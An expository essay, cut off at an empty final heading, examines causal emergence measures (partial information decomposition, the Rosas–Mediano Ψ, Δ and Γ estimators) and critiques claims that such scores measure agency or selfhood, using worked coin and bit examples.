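# Causal emergence and agency: can an agent be measured by what it alone predicts?

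## What is being claimed about agents and prediction?

Causal emergence refers to a group of measures, most of them from information theory, that compare a system described as a whole with the same system described in more detail. Researchers have computed such measures for brains, gene networks and artificial neural networks, and some read a high score as a sign that the system is an integrated agent. Pigozzi and Levin (2026) write in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* that causal emergence measures "the degree to which an agent exerts unique predictive power on its future". They applied the measure to neural networks that learn by trial and error, and they treat the score as a measure of "selfhood", or of how well integrated an agent's components are. In their analogy, ants from a single colony coordinate through pheromone marks, so as a group they should score higher than ants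 from several colonies.

Predictive power has an exact meaning in information theory, but "unique" makes sense only in comparison with something that lacks that power, and the line includes no such comparison. "Exerts" suggests causation, which is a stronger claim than prediction.

### Why anyone wants such a number

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a popular 1999 textbook's statement that "there is no universally accepted definition of the term agent", and that has changed little since. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers also apply looser conditions for agency than people who study human agency do.

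*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fairly standard account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its actions in light of those goals. The paper argues that checking any of these four conditions first requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling down the hill. Such goals have to be ruled out as meaningless, and the paper argues that the observer supplies the basis for doing so.

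Watching a system's behaviour more closely may not show whether it is an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, point out that the best poker player at the table can lose to bad cards, and that two systems with the same outward behaviour can work quite differently inside. They want a measurable criterion that applies whatever the system is made of. They propose, as a necessary condition only, that an agent's past activity must change how it transforms its inputs.

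Biology gives a reason to compare wholes with parts. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin considers a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Skin cells touch the lever and intestinal cells receive the reward, so no single cell has both experiences. If anything owns the memory that links the two, it is the collection of cells. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (2025), Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin go further, suggesting that learning can "reify the existence of an agent emerging over its parts".

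Information theory is appealing here because its formulas can be applied to recordings alone, without anyone having to guess the system's goals first. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, call information a "common currency" for comparing very different systems, because the same calculation works on gene activity, electrode voltages and the activations of artificial neurons. Someone must still decide what to record and how to divide it up, so the worry that Abel and colleagues raise about the observer's choices remains.

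### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable before looking at it. If the values x of a variable X have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two separate fair coins together have 2 bits. A two-headed coin has 0 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because an observer who always guesses heads will usually be right.

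Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the observer knows X. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result correctly, the note and the toss share 1 bit of information. If the writer gets it wrong one time in ten, at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. An unrelated coin shares no information with the toss. Pigozzi and Levin mistakenly describe mutual information as the uncertainty left about Y after observing X. That is the conditional entropy, which is zero for a perfect predictor. Mutual information is symmetric, so the note predicts the toss as well as the toss predicts the note. When one variable comes earlier than the other, only their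 order in time gives the "prediction" a direction.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is what X adds about Y for an observer who already knows Z. It can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). Take two accurate notes of the same toss: each alone gives 1 bit about the toss, but the second note adds nothing for someone who has read the first. Now take two fair coins, and let Y be whether they match. Seeing the first coin alone leaves the chance of a match at one half, so it gives 0 bits. For someone who has already seen the second coin, the first coin settles the matter and gives 1 bit. A simple rule, the chain rule, ties these quantities together: what X and Z jointly predict about Y is what Z predicts plus what X adds, or

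I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

The matching coins show that conditional mutual information is not the same as "what X alone predicts". It is a full bit for the first coin, though that coin predicts nothing on its own. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to an earlier measure of emergence by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Under Seth's criterion, a property of the whole could count as autonomous even if its present value on its own carried no information about its future. The paper proposes splitting information into finer parts, some belonging to one source and some available only from several sources together.

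### What the parts already fix

An analyst first divides a system into parts, such as cells, genes or neurons, and records the state of every part at regular times. X is the state of all the parts now, and X′ is their state at some later time. A macro feature V is a property that the analyst computes from the whole state. For example, Rosas and colleagues treat the individual birds in a simulated flock as the parts and use the flock's centre of mass as V.

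Philosophers have long held that such features depend on what lies beneath them, a relation usually called supervenience. *Emergent Properties* (O'Connor, 2020) gives the example of a tornado, whose properties do not "float free" of the dust, debris and smaller constituents that compose it, although one can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. Rosas and colleagues turn supervenience into a statistical condition, I(V;X′|X) = 0, which means that once an observer knows the full present state of the parts, X, the macro feature V adds nothing about their future, X′. Any feature computed from the present state meets this condition, and so does a feature with some measurement noise, provided that the noise has no bearing on the future.

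The condition can fail in practice. Rosas and colleagues studied macaques reaching for objects while 64 electrodes recorded from the surface of the brain. They could not use the wrist's actual position as a macro feature of the recordings, presumably because electrodes miss much of what moves an arm, so the position may carry information that the recordings lack. Instead, they used the wrist position that a program decoded from the electrode signals, which is by construction a function of those signals.

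Supervenience creates an obvious difficulty for the claim about agents. Apply the chain rule to V and X together, in both orders:

I(X;X′) + I(V;X′|X) = I(V;X′) + I(X;X′|V).

Supervenience makes the second term on the left zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that

I(V;X′) ≤ I(X;X′).

By the data processing inequality, no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about something else. If an agent is a macro feature of its cells or neurons, it therefore never predicts more than their complete state does, and in that sense it has no unique predictive power.

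Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that a property computable from the parts, yet with power the parts lack, can look like an oxymoron. They answer that supervenience concerns a single moment, while prediction concerns what comes later. Time cannot be the whole answer, because the inequality just derived is already about the future. The macro feature can predict something unique because their theory compares it with individual parts, or groups of parts up to a chosen size, each taken separately, and not with the full state.

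Even then, predicting more than any single part is easier than predicting something that the parts do not separately supply. Suppose two fair coins lie untouched on a table, so their later state is the same as their present one. The full state predicts 2 bits, the number of heads predicts 1.5 bits, and each coin predicts 1 bit. The head count therefore predicts more than either coin, though it cannot predict more than the full state, from which it is computed. But someone who checks the coins one at a time and combines the results also gets all 2 bits, so the head count adds nothing to what the coins separately supply.

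### Unique compared with what?

Pigozzi and Levin calculate a score that compares an agent with its parts. The parts are the neurons in one layer of a network, and the whole is the joint activity of that layer. Pigozzi and Levin leave interactions between the agent and its environment for later work, so a high score does not directly show whether the network predicts its own future better than its surroundings do.

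An invented example shows that those two questions can have different answers. An operator decides once, at random, whether two coins will match or differ. Every minute the operator tosses the first coin again and places the second to fit that decision. Neither coin alone predicts anything about the next minute, but the pair provides one full bit of prediction, because coins that match now will match again and coins that differ will differ again. Someone who already knows the operator's decision learns nothing more about the next minute from the coins. The pair therefore has unique predictive power relative to its parts but none relative to its environment, which includes the operator. Most people would say that the operator is the agent here, if anything is.

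Comparing an agent with its environment seems closer to the ordinary idea that agents act on the world instead of being acted on. But the comparison requires a boundary between the two, and Abel and colleagues note that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. For example, a person using a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick.

One can also hold the system fixed and compare descriptions of it. Someone who knows only that a thermostat is there to keep a room at 20° can predict that the heating will come on after a window opens, without knowing anything about the wiring. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that what makes something an agent is, roughly, the usefulness of describing it in terms of goals. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could formalise this idea by choosing among descriptions according to their predictive or explanatory power. "Unique" would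 then mean that describing the system as an agent predicts behaviour that other descriptions miss. The data processing inequality also applies here. If the goal description can be computed from the full physical state, an observer with that state and unlimited time to calculate would gain nothing from it, so the comparison has to take into account what real observers can measure and work out. Kagan and colleagues object that making agency relative to an observer's frame turns it into a property of a perspective rather than of the system. The objection has some force, but other people can check how well a given description predicts for an observer with given data.

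Erik Hoel, whose work gave causal emergence its name, compares descriptions of the same system at different scales. *Engineering Emergence* (2025), which extends his theory, gives the example of a computer, which can be described by its circuits or by its software. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) defines causal emergence as occurring when a measure of causation is higher for the coarse description than for the fine one. Ordinary mutual information cannot produce that result because, again by the data processing inequality, the coarse descriptions now and later cannot share more bits than the full states do. Hoel and colleagues therefore calculate with different probabilities, which cover the transitions a system could make as well as those it does make. The Institute for Advanced Study, where Hoel was a visitor, presented the theory as a reply to the idea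 that agents do not exist because agency does not exist among atoms.

Two different methods share the name "causal emergence", which makes them easy to confuse. Pigozzi and Levin cite a 2013 paper by Hoel and colleagues for the idea that causal emergence measures how far a whole exceeds the sum of its parts, but they compute their scores with the method that Rosas, Mediano and their colleagues developed. Those scores are therefore not evidence for Hoel's claim about scales.

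### Prediction and intervention

"Causal" has two meanings in this literature. In the sense associated with the economist Clive Granger, one process causes another if its past helps predict the other's future beyond what the other relevant records already predict. Observation is enough to establish this. In the sense associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. Establishing this requires experiments or a trustworthy model of how the system works.

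The operator's two coins show the difference between the two senses. In a recording of the coins alone, matching now predicts matching later, so the pair counts as a cause of its own future in Granger's sense. But if a bystander turns one coin over, the operator goes on as before and the next minute's coins are unaffected, so the pair causes nothing in Pearl's sense. The results differ because the recording leaves out the operator's decision. If the recording includes that decision, the coins no longer improve the prediction, and the pair is not a cause in either sense.

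Mediano and colleagues say that their framework belongs to neither school, which seems right for the formulas themselves. Their input is a joint probability distribution over present and future states. If that distribution comes from interventions, and the system meets some further technical conditions, the results provide some information about causes in Pearl's sense. If it comes from passive observation, the results should generally be read as statements about prediction. The two readings coincide when the analyst has measured every relevant variable, which is very hard to do for a cell or a brain.

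This requirement is also hard to meet for an artificial agent, unless the analyst also records the world in which the agent acts. Some of the networks that Pigozzi and Levin trained have no memory, so their activity at one step has no direct connection to their activity at the next. The network acts, the environment responds, and the new situation produces new activity. The environment's present state also affects both the current activity and the situation that follows, much as the operator's decision affects successive pairs of coins, but the calculation includes only the activity. The scores measure how well a network's activity predicts its later activity. Testing whether the activity "exerts" anything on that future would require experiments that alter the activity and observe what follows, and Pigozzi and Levin say that their results cannot establish causality.

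## How can a whole predict what none of its parts predicts?

The operator's two coins together predict one bit of their joint future, though neither coin predicts anything alone. Measuring such cases requires separating the information the parts carry individually from the information they carry only together. Conditional mutual information mixes the two, so Rosas and colleagues built their definition of causal emergence on partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer (2010) proposed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

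### Splitting what two sources carry

PID starts from a target, the variable to predict, and several sources, which carry information about it. With two sources, Williams and Beer distinguish three kinds of information. Redundant information is what each source carries on its own. Unique information is what only one source carries. Synergistic information, or synergy, is what the sources carry only in combination. Mediano and colleagues give the example of our two eyes. We still see the colours of a scene with either eye closed, so that information is redundant, but stereoscopic depth requires both eyes, so it is synergistic.

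Coin tosses give pure examples of redundant, unique and synergistic information. Let the target Y be a fair coin toss. If the sources X₁ and X₂ are both accurate notes of the toss, either note gives the full bit, so the bit is redundant. If X₂ is a blank page instead, the bit is unique to X₁. For synergy, let X₁ and X₂ be two independent fair tosses and let Y be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one toss leaves Y at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines Y, so the bit is synergistic.

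Most real cases are mixtures, and the pieces have to add up:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Subtracting the last line from the top one gives the conditional mutual information I(X₁;Y|X₂) as unique information plus synergy, Un₁ + Syn. Because synergy is included, a coin that predicts nothing alone can still have a full bit of conditional mutual information. Subtracting both lower lines from the top one gives Syn − Red. Researchers had long used this difference, up to its sign, to describe interactions among variables, and had struggled to interpret its negative values. Williams and Beer explained that it confounds redundancy with synergy, so it can be zero even when a system has plenty of both.

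These three equations have four unknowns, so PID needs one more rule, usually a formula for redundancy. Williams and Beer proposed taking the least information that any source gives about each possible outcome of the target, then averaging over outcomes. A simpler formula, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Both formulas give the expected answers for the notes, the blank page and the XOR. Researchers disagree about cases in which each source carries different information.

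The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of sources. With three sources, one piece is the information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. The general count in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) comes to 18 pieces for three sources and 166 for four, with only 7 and 15 equations, respectively, to constrain them. Rosas and colleagues keep the number manageable by adding the pieces up into a few broad groups.

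### The definition and its order

Rosas and colleagues treat the macro feature V as one more source alongside the parts, and the later state X′ as the target. They call V causally emergent of order k if

Un⁽ᵏ⁾(V;X′|X) > 0.

The left side is the information about X′ that V carries and that no group of k or fewer parts carries on its own, though larger groups may carry it. At k = 1 the analyst compares V with each part singly, and at k = 2 with each pair as well. A feature that is emergent at some order is also emergent at every lower order, so raising k makes the condition harder to meet. Mediano and colleagues note that most published empirical results use k = 1, where V is compared only with single parts, such as individual electrodes.

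An example with three bits shows how emergence depends on the order. Suppose that bits A and B keep matching or keep differing, while everything else about the three bits is random. Whether A and B match is emergent at order 1, because it can't be determined from any single bit, but not at order 2, because it can be determined from A and B together. Now suppose instead that the parity of all three bits persists, meaning that the number of 1s stays even or stays odd. Parity is emergent at both order 1 and order 2, because it can't be determined from only one or two of the bits. It is not emergent at order 3, where the comparison includes all three bits together.

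The same thing happens in every system once k equals the number of parts, because the full state X is then among the competitors. V supervenes on X, so it adds nothing for an observer who knows X, and no unique information is left. A system of n parts can therefore have emergent features only up to order n − 1. Rosas and colleagues describe an emergent feature as having influence that no part of the system mediates, which has to mean that no single part or group of up to k parts mediates it on its own.

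In the appendix of their preprint, Rosas and colleagues require that Un⁽ᵏ⁾(V;X′|X) never exceed I(V;X′|X). This could mislead a reader who takes X to mean the full state, because supervenience would then make the limit zero and nothing could be emergent at any order. The requirement works if X stands for each group of up to k parts in turn. V's unique information then cannot exceed what V adds about X′ once that group is known. So a feature that anyone could compute from a single part is never emergent.

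### Why emergence comes down to synergy

To apply the definition, an analyst needs a candidate for V, and for a brain or a gene network there may be no obvious one. Rosas and colleagues get around this with a theorem. Let Syn⁽ᵏ⁾(X;X′) be the information about the future that the full state carries and that no group of k or fewer parts carries on its own. Their Theorem 1 states that a system has a causally emergent feature of order k if and only if

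Syn⁽ᵏ⁾(X;X′) > 0.

They also show that no macro feature can exceed this amount:

Un⁽ᵏ⁾(V;X′|X) ≤ Syn⁽ᵏ⁾(X;X′).

They therefore call the synergy the system's emergence capacity. Its value depends on how the analyst has divided the system into parts.

Both results follow from taking the full state itself as the feature, V = X. The synergy is defined as the information that X carries and no group of up to k parts carries on its own. If the synergy is positive, then at least one emergent feature exists, namely X. Conversely, any other macro feature is a function of X, perhaps with some irrelevant noise, and Rosas and colleagues assume that processing a source cannot create unique information. No feature can therefore have more unique information than X, so if the synergy is zero, every feature has zero unique information.

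The proof is short because it uses the system's full state as the emergent feature. Rosas and colleagues concede that the full state is usually a poor way to represent what has emerged, since it also carries a lot of uninteresting information, and that in practice one may want a feature that is shorter to describe. A positive capacity guarantees only that the parts jointly predict something that small groups of them don't, and not that a compact feature, such as a flock's centre of mass, captures it.

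### Where the information ends up

PID sorts information by where it comes from but treats the whole future as a single target. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) also sorts it by where it ends up. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version. In a system with two parts, information can be redundant, unique to part 1, unique to part 2, or synergistic now, and it can be any of these four later, which makes 16 pieces. For example, Un₁→Un₂ is information that only part 1 carries now and only part 2 carries later, so it has moved from part 1 to part 2. ΦID supplies 15 equations for the 16 unknowns, so like PID it needs an extra rule for redundancy.

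The emergence capacity consists of the four pieces that begin as synergy. Three of them, Syn→Un₁, Syn→Un₂ and Syn→Red, end up in individual parts. Rosas and colleagues call their sum downward causation, D, because the joint state now predicts what single parts will do. The remaining piece, Syn→Syn, is causal decoupling, G: the information is in the combination now and is still only in the combination later. Together they make up the whole capacity:

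Syn = D + G.

The same split applies to larger systems at each order k. A feature shows downward causation if it has unique information about the future of some group of k parts. It shows causal decoupling if its present and future values share information that no group of k or fewer parts carries at either time. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has features of each type exactly when the corresponding quantity, D or G, is positive.

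Information can also go from a part to the whole. Suppose one bit now determines whether two bits will match later, while each later bit on its own is random. Mediano and colleagues call this upward causation. It adds nothing to the emergence capacity, because a single part carries the information at the start, even though the outcome is visible only in the pair.

### Two bits, worked through

A system of two bits, left and right, has four possible present states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which we assume are equally likely. Its parity is even when the bits match and odd when they differ.

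In one of the examples that Rosas and colleagues give, the parity tends to persist and everything else is random. Let it stay the same with probability 0.9. From 00, the system then moves to 00 or 11 with probability 0.45 each, and to 01 or 10 with probability 0.05 each. Someone who predicts that the parity will stay the same is wrong one time in ten, so the present parity predicts the later parity by

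1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits,

just like the note-taker who gets one toss in ten wrong. The left bit alone predicts nothing, because the right bit is equally likely to make the parity even or odd, and the same goes for the right bit. Even the full state predicts neither later bit, since from 00 the later left bit is 0 with probability 0.45 + 0.05, or one half. Yet the full state predicts the later pair by 0.531 bits, all of it through the parity. The capacity is therefore 0.531 bits, with no downward causation, and Rosas and colleagues call this pure causal decoupling. A parity that flipped nine times in ten would score the same, because the measure depends on predictability and not on whether anything stays constant.

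Rosas and colleagues describe such a feature as a "statistical ghost" that perpetuates itself without any part influencing it or being influenced by it. If each bit were updated with its own independent randomness, a present state that predicted neither bit could not predict the pair either, so something must coordinate the two bits within each step. It might be an interaction too fast for the recording to capture, or an outside influence that nobody recorded. The operator's coins are the same system with the probability of keeping the parity raised to 1, and the operator coordinates them.

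An XOR gate, a standard component of digital electronics, can produce downward causation, or "the whole acting on a part". Suppose the gate sets the left bit to the parity of the present state (0 if the bits match, 1 if they differ), and the right bit becomes a fresh coin flip. The full state then predicts the later left bit perfectly, but neither present bit predicts anything alone. The capacity is 1 bit, and all of it is downward causation because the information ends up in a single part.

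Rosas and colleagues also combine the two rules, so that the next left bit equals the present parity and the next pair keeps that parity with some probability. They say that the two effects then coexist independently, but their own measures do not seem to support this. The future depends on the present only through its parity, so at most 1 bit of the future is predictable, and the next left bit contains all of it. D is therefore 1 and G is 0. Placing the two earlier systems side by side as one four-bit system does produce both effects, with 1 bit of downward causation and 0.531 bits of decoupling.

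An older type of score, from research on integrated information, doesn't capture these differences. It is what the whole system predicts about its future minus what each part predicts about its own. Mediano and colleagues apply it to the XOR system, to a system that always preserves parity, and to one in which the right bit copies the left while the left becomes random. All three score 1, but the copying system has no synergy, since its single bit of information only moves from one part to the other.

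### Between weak and strong emergence

Philosophers usually divide emergence into strong and weak. A strongly emergent property depends entirely on the parts but has causal influence that the parts do not fully account for, an idea that critics have called "uncomfortably like magic". In the philosopher Mark Bedau's account of weak emergence, the parts produce the property in such a complicated way that nobody can derive it without simulating the system step by step.

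Rosas and colleagues place their theory between these positions. They write that it "is about predictive power, not 'explicability'", and is therefore unrelated to the strong emergence discussed by the philosopher David Chalmers. It also differs from Bedau's weak emergence, because the parity systems are simple enough that anyone can work out their behaviour without a long simulation. It is compatible with looser notions of weak emergence, such as Seth's. It also quantifies downward causation, an idea from strong emergence. They present the result as an attempt to reconcile the two camps, showing "how 'strong' a 'weak' framework can be".

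The paper's vocabulary is probably stronger than its results justify. Someone who knows both bits and the update rule can explain everything the XOR system does, including its downward causation. The system resists reduction only in that it can't be predicted from one bit at a time. A philosopher who thinks strong emergence is impossible could accept every theorem in the paper.

### Two coins that nobody touches

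On the assumptions that Rosas and colleagues make, the definition also gives the two fair coins lying untouched on a table an emergence capacity of 1 bit. One would expect zero, because someone who reads the coins one at a time learns all 2 bits of their future.

The coins' parity now (whether they match) perfectly predicts their later parity, which neither coin alone predicts at all. The coins therefore have a full bit of synergy about the later parity. To justify the tests they run on data, Rosas and colleagues assume that synergy about a target is never smaller than synergy about something computed from that target. The later parity is computed from the later coins, so the synergy about the later coins must be at least 1 bit. It cannot be more than 1 bit, because the PID equations make synergy equal to redundancy here, and redundancy cannot exceed the 1 bit that each coin carries. Each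 coin's future depends only on its own present, so all of this synergy is decoupling rather than downward causation.

| Two-bit system | Full state predicts | Emergence capacity | Downward causation | Causal decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity stays the same with probability 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Left bit becomes the parity, right bit is random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right bit copies the left, left bit is random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
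| Two coins lie untouched | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The match between the coins is a lasting fact about the pair that no single coin reveals, so one could defend counting it as emergence. But that standard is easy to meet, since the coins meet it even though they do not interact and nothing coordinates them. A positive emergence capacity therefore cannot by itself show that the parts of a system are working together.

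### The disagreement over redundancy

The untouched coins also have 1 bit of redundancy under both Williams and Beer's formula and minimum mutual information, although the coins are independent. Each coin supplies 1 bit, and the formulas compare only the amounts, not which coin each bit describes. Many researchers find this unacceptable and would prefer a rule under which two independent sources have no redundancy about a target that consists of just those two sources. With such a rule, the coins' synergy also falls to zero, which matches intuition.

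That rule causes its own problem once there are three sources. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, retell a known counterexample in which the sources are two independent bits and their XOR, and the target is all three together. Any two of these variables determine the third. This gives three pieces of 1 bit, each available either from one variable or from the other two together. The pieces add up to 3 bits, but the system contains only 2. The example is in effect the pair of untouched coins with parity added as the macro feature. The unique-information account always adds V as a source, so it needs at least three sources even for a system of two parts.

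Lyu and colleagues argue that better axioms will not solve the problem. They construct two systems that have identical pieces, provided each piece is the kind of information its label describes, but different total information. No general formula can therefore recover the total from the pieces. They mention causal emergence as one application of PID.

Matthias and colleagues reach a similar impasse from basic principles of information theory. They prove that a PID cannot have all three of the following properties: no piece is ever negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and redundancy obeys a chain rule for the target. The chain rule means that redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about one part plus redundancy about the other once the first is known. For the untouched coins, this rule gives zero redundancy, because only one coin carries any information about each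 part of the target. A theory that assigns them 1 bit therefore violates the chain rule, which is defensible because every PID must lack at least one of the three properties.

Unique information is just as contested. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *A Perspective on Unique Information*, discuss a case in which one of two sources, picked at random each time, shows the target's value while the other shows a zero. Each source carries half a bit about the target. If we treat the sources as inputs that produce the target, each half bit is unique, because only one source shows the target's value at a time. If we treat them as noisy observations of the target, their statistical relations to it are identical, so the half bit is redundant and a further half bit is synergistic. If the target were the system's own future, the emergence capacity would be zero on the first view and half a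 bit on the second.

Rosas and colleagues say that their theory does not depend on any particular formula, only on a few general properties. They point out that minimum mutual information has these properties, so the theorems apply to at least one formula. But anyone who insists that unrelated coins share no information has to reject at least one of the properties, and with it some of the results.

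## How is the measure computed from data?

The definitions of causal emergence use exact probabilities, which researchers must estimate from finite recordings. Even a system of ten on-off parts has 1,024 possible states, and so about a million possible pairs of present and future states. Mediano and colleagues describe two methods. An analyst can choose a macro feature and test it with a formula that uses the parts one at a time, which works for large systems. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the emergence capacity without choosing a macro feature, but this is rarely practical for more than two parts.

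### Testing a chosen feature

Rosas and colleagues test a macro feature V by comparing how well it predicts its own later value, V′, with how well the single parts predict V′:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′).

Here Xⱼ is the present state of part j, and the sum runs over all the parts. A positive Ψ guarantees that the system has synergy. V depends on the full state X, so X predicts V′ at least as well as V does. The single-part predictions together include everything about V′ that any part carries on its own, so whatever X predicts beyond their total must be synergy. And because V′ depends on the later state X′, the synergy about X′ is at least as large as the synergy about V′. In symbols,

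Ψ ≤ I(X;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′) ≤ Syn(X;V′) ≤ Syn(X;X′).

Ψ is therefore a lower bound on the emergence capacity for every redundancy formula that has the properties Rosas and colleagues assume.

They also make the stronger claim that a positive Ψ makes V itself emergent, but their proof shows only that the system has some emergent feature. Suppose two bits keep their parity while an unrelated coin keeps the same face up. The parity has a Ψ of 1 bit. However, the coin and the parity each carry 1 bit about the system's future, and minimum mutual information counts these as the same bit. The parity then has no unique information, so by the formal definition it is not emergent.

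Two companion quantities help to distinguish the kinds of emergence:

Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′).

Δ is the largest result of applying the same comparison to each later part. A positive Δ guarantees downward causation. Γ is the most that V predicts about any single later part. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V predicts its own future but not the future of any single part, which is called causal decoupling. In real data Γ is never exactly zero, so researchers check whether it is much smaller than Ψ.

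The two-bit systems show why all three are useful. When parity persists with probability 0.9, taking parity as V gives a Ψ of 0.531 bits, with Δ and Γ both zero. In the XOR system, the left bit becomes the present parity and the right bit is random. The present parity therefore doesn't predict the later parity, and Ψ is zero, but Δ is 1 bit and detects the emergence that Ψ misses.

### Reading the sign of Ψ

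A negative Ψ is inconclusive about emergence, because Ψ subtracts redundant information too many times. If m parts each carry the same bit of information about V′, that bit counts at most once in I(V;V′) but m times in the sum that Ψ subtracts. It therefore contributes at most 1 − m bits to Ψ, which is 0 for one part and −9 for ten.

Suppose each of ten parts holds a copy of the same coin toss, which persists over time, and a separate bit of its own. The parity of the ten separate bits also persists. If V consists of the toss and the parity, it predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each part predicts 1 bit of V′, the toss, so Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is emergent. If V is the parity alone, Ψ is 1.

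Ψ can be positive even when the parts of a system don't interact. For example, let V be the number of heads among ten untouched coins. The head count predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 2.71 bits. Each coin alone predicts only about 0.08 bits of the later count, because the count depends mostly on the other nine. These ten values add up to 0.77 bits, so Ψ is about 1.9 bits. Totals and averages of unrelated but persistent parts generally have a positive Ψ for the same reason, just as two untouched coins have a positive emergence capacity.

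The test also fails if V is not a function of the parts. Rosas and colleagues note that any series that predicts itself but is unrelated to the system gives a positive Ψ. For example, the phase of the moon would count as an emergent feature of a fish tank.

### Three test cases from 2020

Rosas and colleagues first tried the formulas on the Game of Life, John Conway's simulation in which the cells of a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, such as "gliders", keep their shape as they travel. For each run, the researchers chose the types and positions of up to two such patterns at random, aimed them at each other on a 15 by 15 grid, and let the simulation go for 1,000 steps. V recorded which types of pattern were present, but not where they were.

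Over 50,000 runs, the mutual information between V and its later value was 0.99. Ψ was 0.58, so the 225 cells taken singly must have together accounted for about 0.41. Γ was only 0.009, which the researchers took as a sign of causal decoupling. Starting the patterns in random places probably helped produce this result, because any given cell was usually off, whichever patterns were present, and so was bound to be a poor predictor. With fixed starting places, one well-chosen cell could have been enough to distinguish a glider from a larger pattern.

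The second case was a flock of ten simulated birds, or "boids", which steer towards the centre of the flock, away from their nearest neighbour and into line with the boids around them. Rosas and colleagues used the centre of mass as V and varied the strength of the avoidance rule. Ψ was positive only at intermediate avoidance, where flocks form and break up. With strong avoidance the boids scatter, and the centre of mass predicts its own future poorly. With no avoidance they circle a slowly moving centre, which predicts its own future well. Ψ is still negative because the boids move so similarly that their separate predictions add up to even more, so this result is inconclusive.

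In the third case, the researchers used the macaque recordings and took V to be the wrist position decoded from the 64 electrodes. They trained the decoder on 60% of the data and calculated Ψ on the rest. For predictions 8 milliseconds ahead, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for predictions up to about 0.2 seconds ahead. They concluded that the movement-related signal is an emergent feature of the cortical activity.

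That conclusion needs a control. A wrist hardly moves in 8 milliseconds, so its decoded position should predict itself well, while any single electrode may contribute little to that position. Repeating the test with a random weighted average of the electrodes would show how much of the score comes from this effect.

### Adding the redundancy back

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct Ψ's repeated subtraction of shared information in steps. Ψ subtracts information shared by all n parts n times instead of once, so the first step adds it back n − 1 times. The second step corrects for information shared by groups of n − 1 parts, accounting for what the first step restored. Later steps continue with smaller groups, down to pairs. An analyst can stop early to save computation.

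Sas and colleagues reran the ten boids with the 2020 settings and three levels of avoidance. The first correction raised Ψ from 0.63 to 0.78 at intermediate avoidance and from −1.39 to 0.66 with no avoidance. With the full correction, scores fell as avoidance increased, and the rigid, circling flock scored highest. The 2020 finding that emergence peaks at intermediate avoidance therefore seems to come from the formula, not the flock, although they want a finer range of settings tested before drawing a firm conclusion.

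They also analysed six recordings of real schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish. Ψ averaged −0.01 before correction and 0.98 after the first step. Δ rose from −1.28 to −1.10 but stayed negative. They took this as a sign that there was no downward causation, but a negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ.

The corrections require the analyst to choose a redundancy formula. Ψ does not, because it consists only of ordinary mutual informations. Sas and colleagues class it among the "Shannon invariants", a term they take from a paper by Gutknecht and colleagues now titled *Shannon observables* (2025). Such measures suit large systems because they avoid calculating the separate pieces of a decomposition. For Ψ, the number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of parts, but the result shows only a balance between synergy and redundancy.

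Sas and colleagues chose minimum mutual information. With that formula, the full correction simplifies to

I(V;V′) − maxⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′),

so the test becomes whether the macro feature predicts its own future better than the best single part does. That is a low bar. The head count of ten untouched coins now scores 2.6 bits, up from 1.9. The correction removes false negatives, as its designers intended, but it makes positive scores even weaker evidence that the parts are coordinated. For the fish, one could build artificial schools by combining individuals from different recordings. If those also scored close to 0.98, the score would not be measuring schooling.

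### Estimating the capacity without a feature

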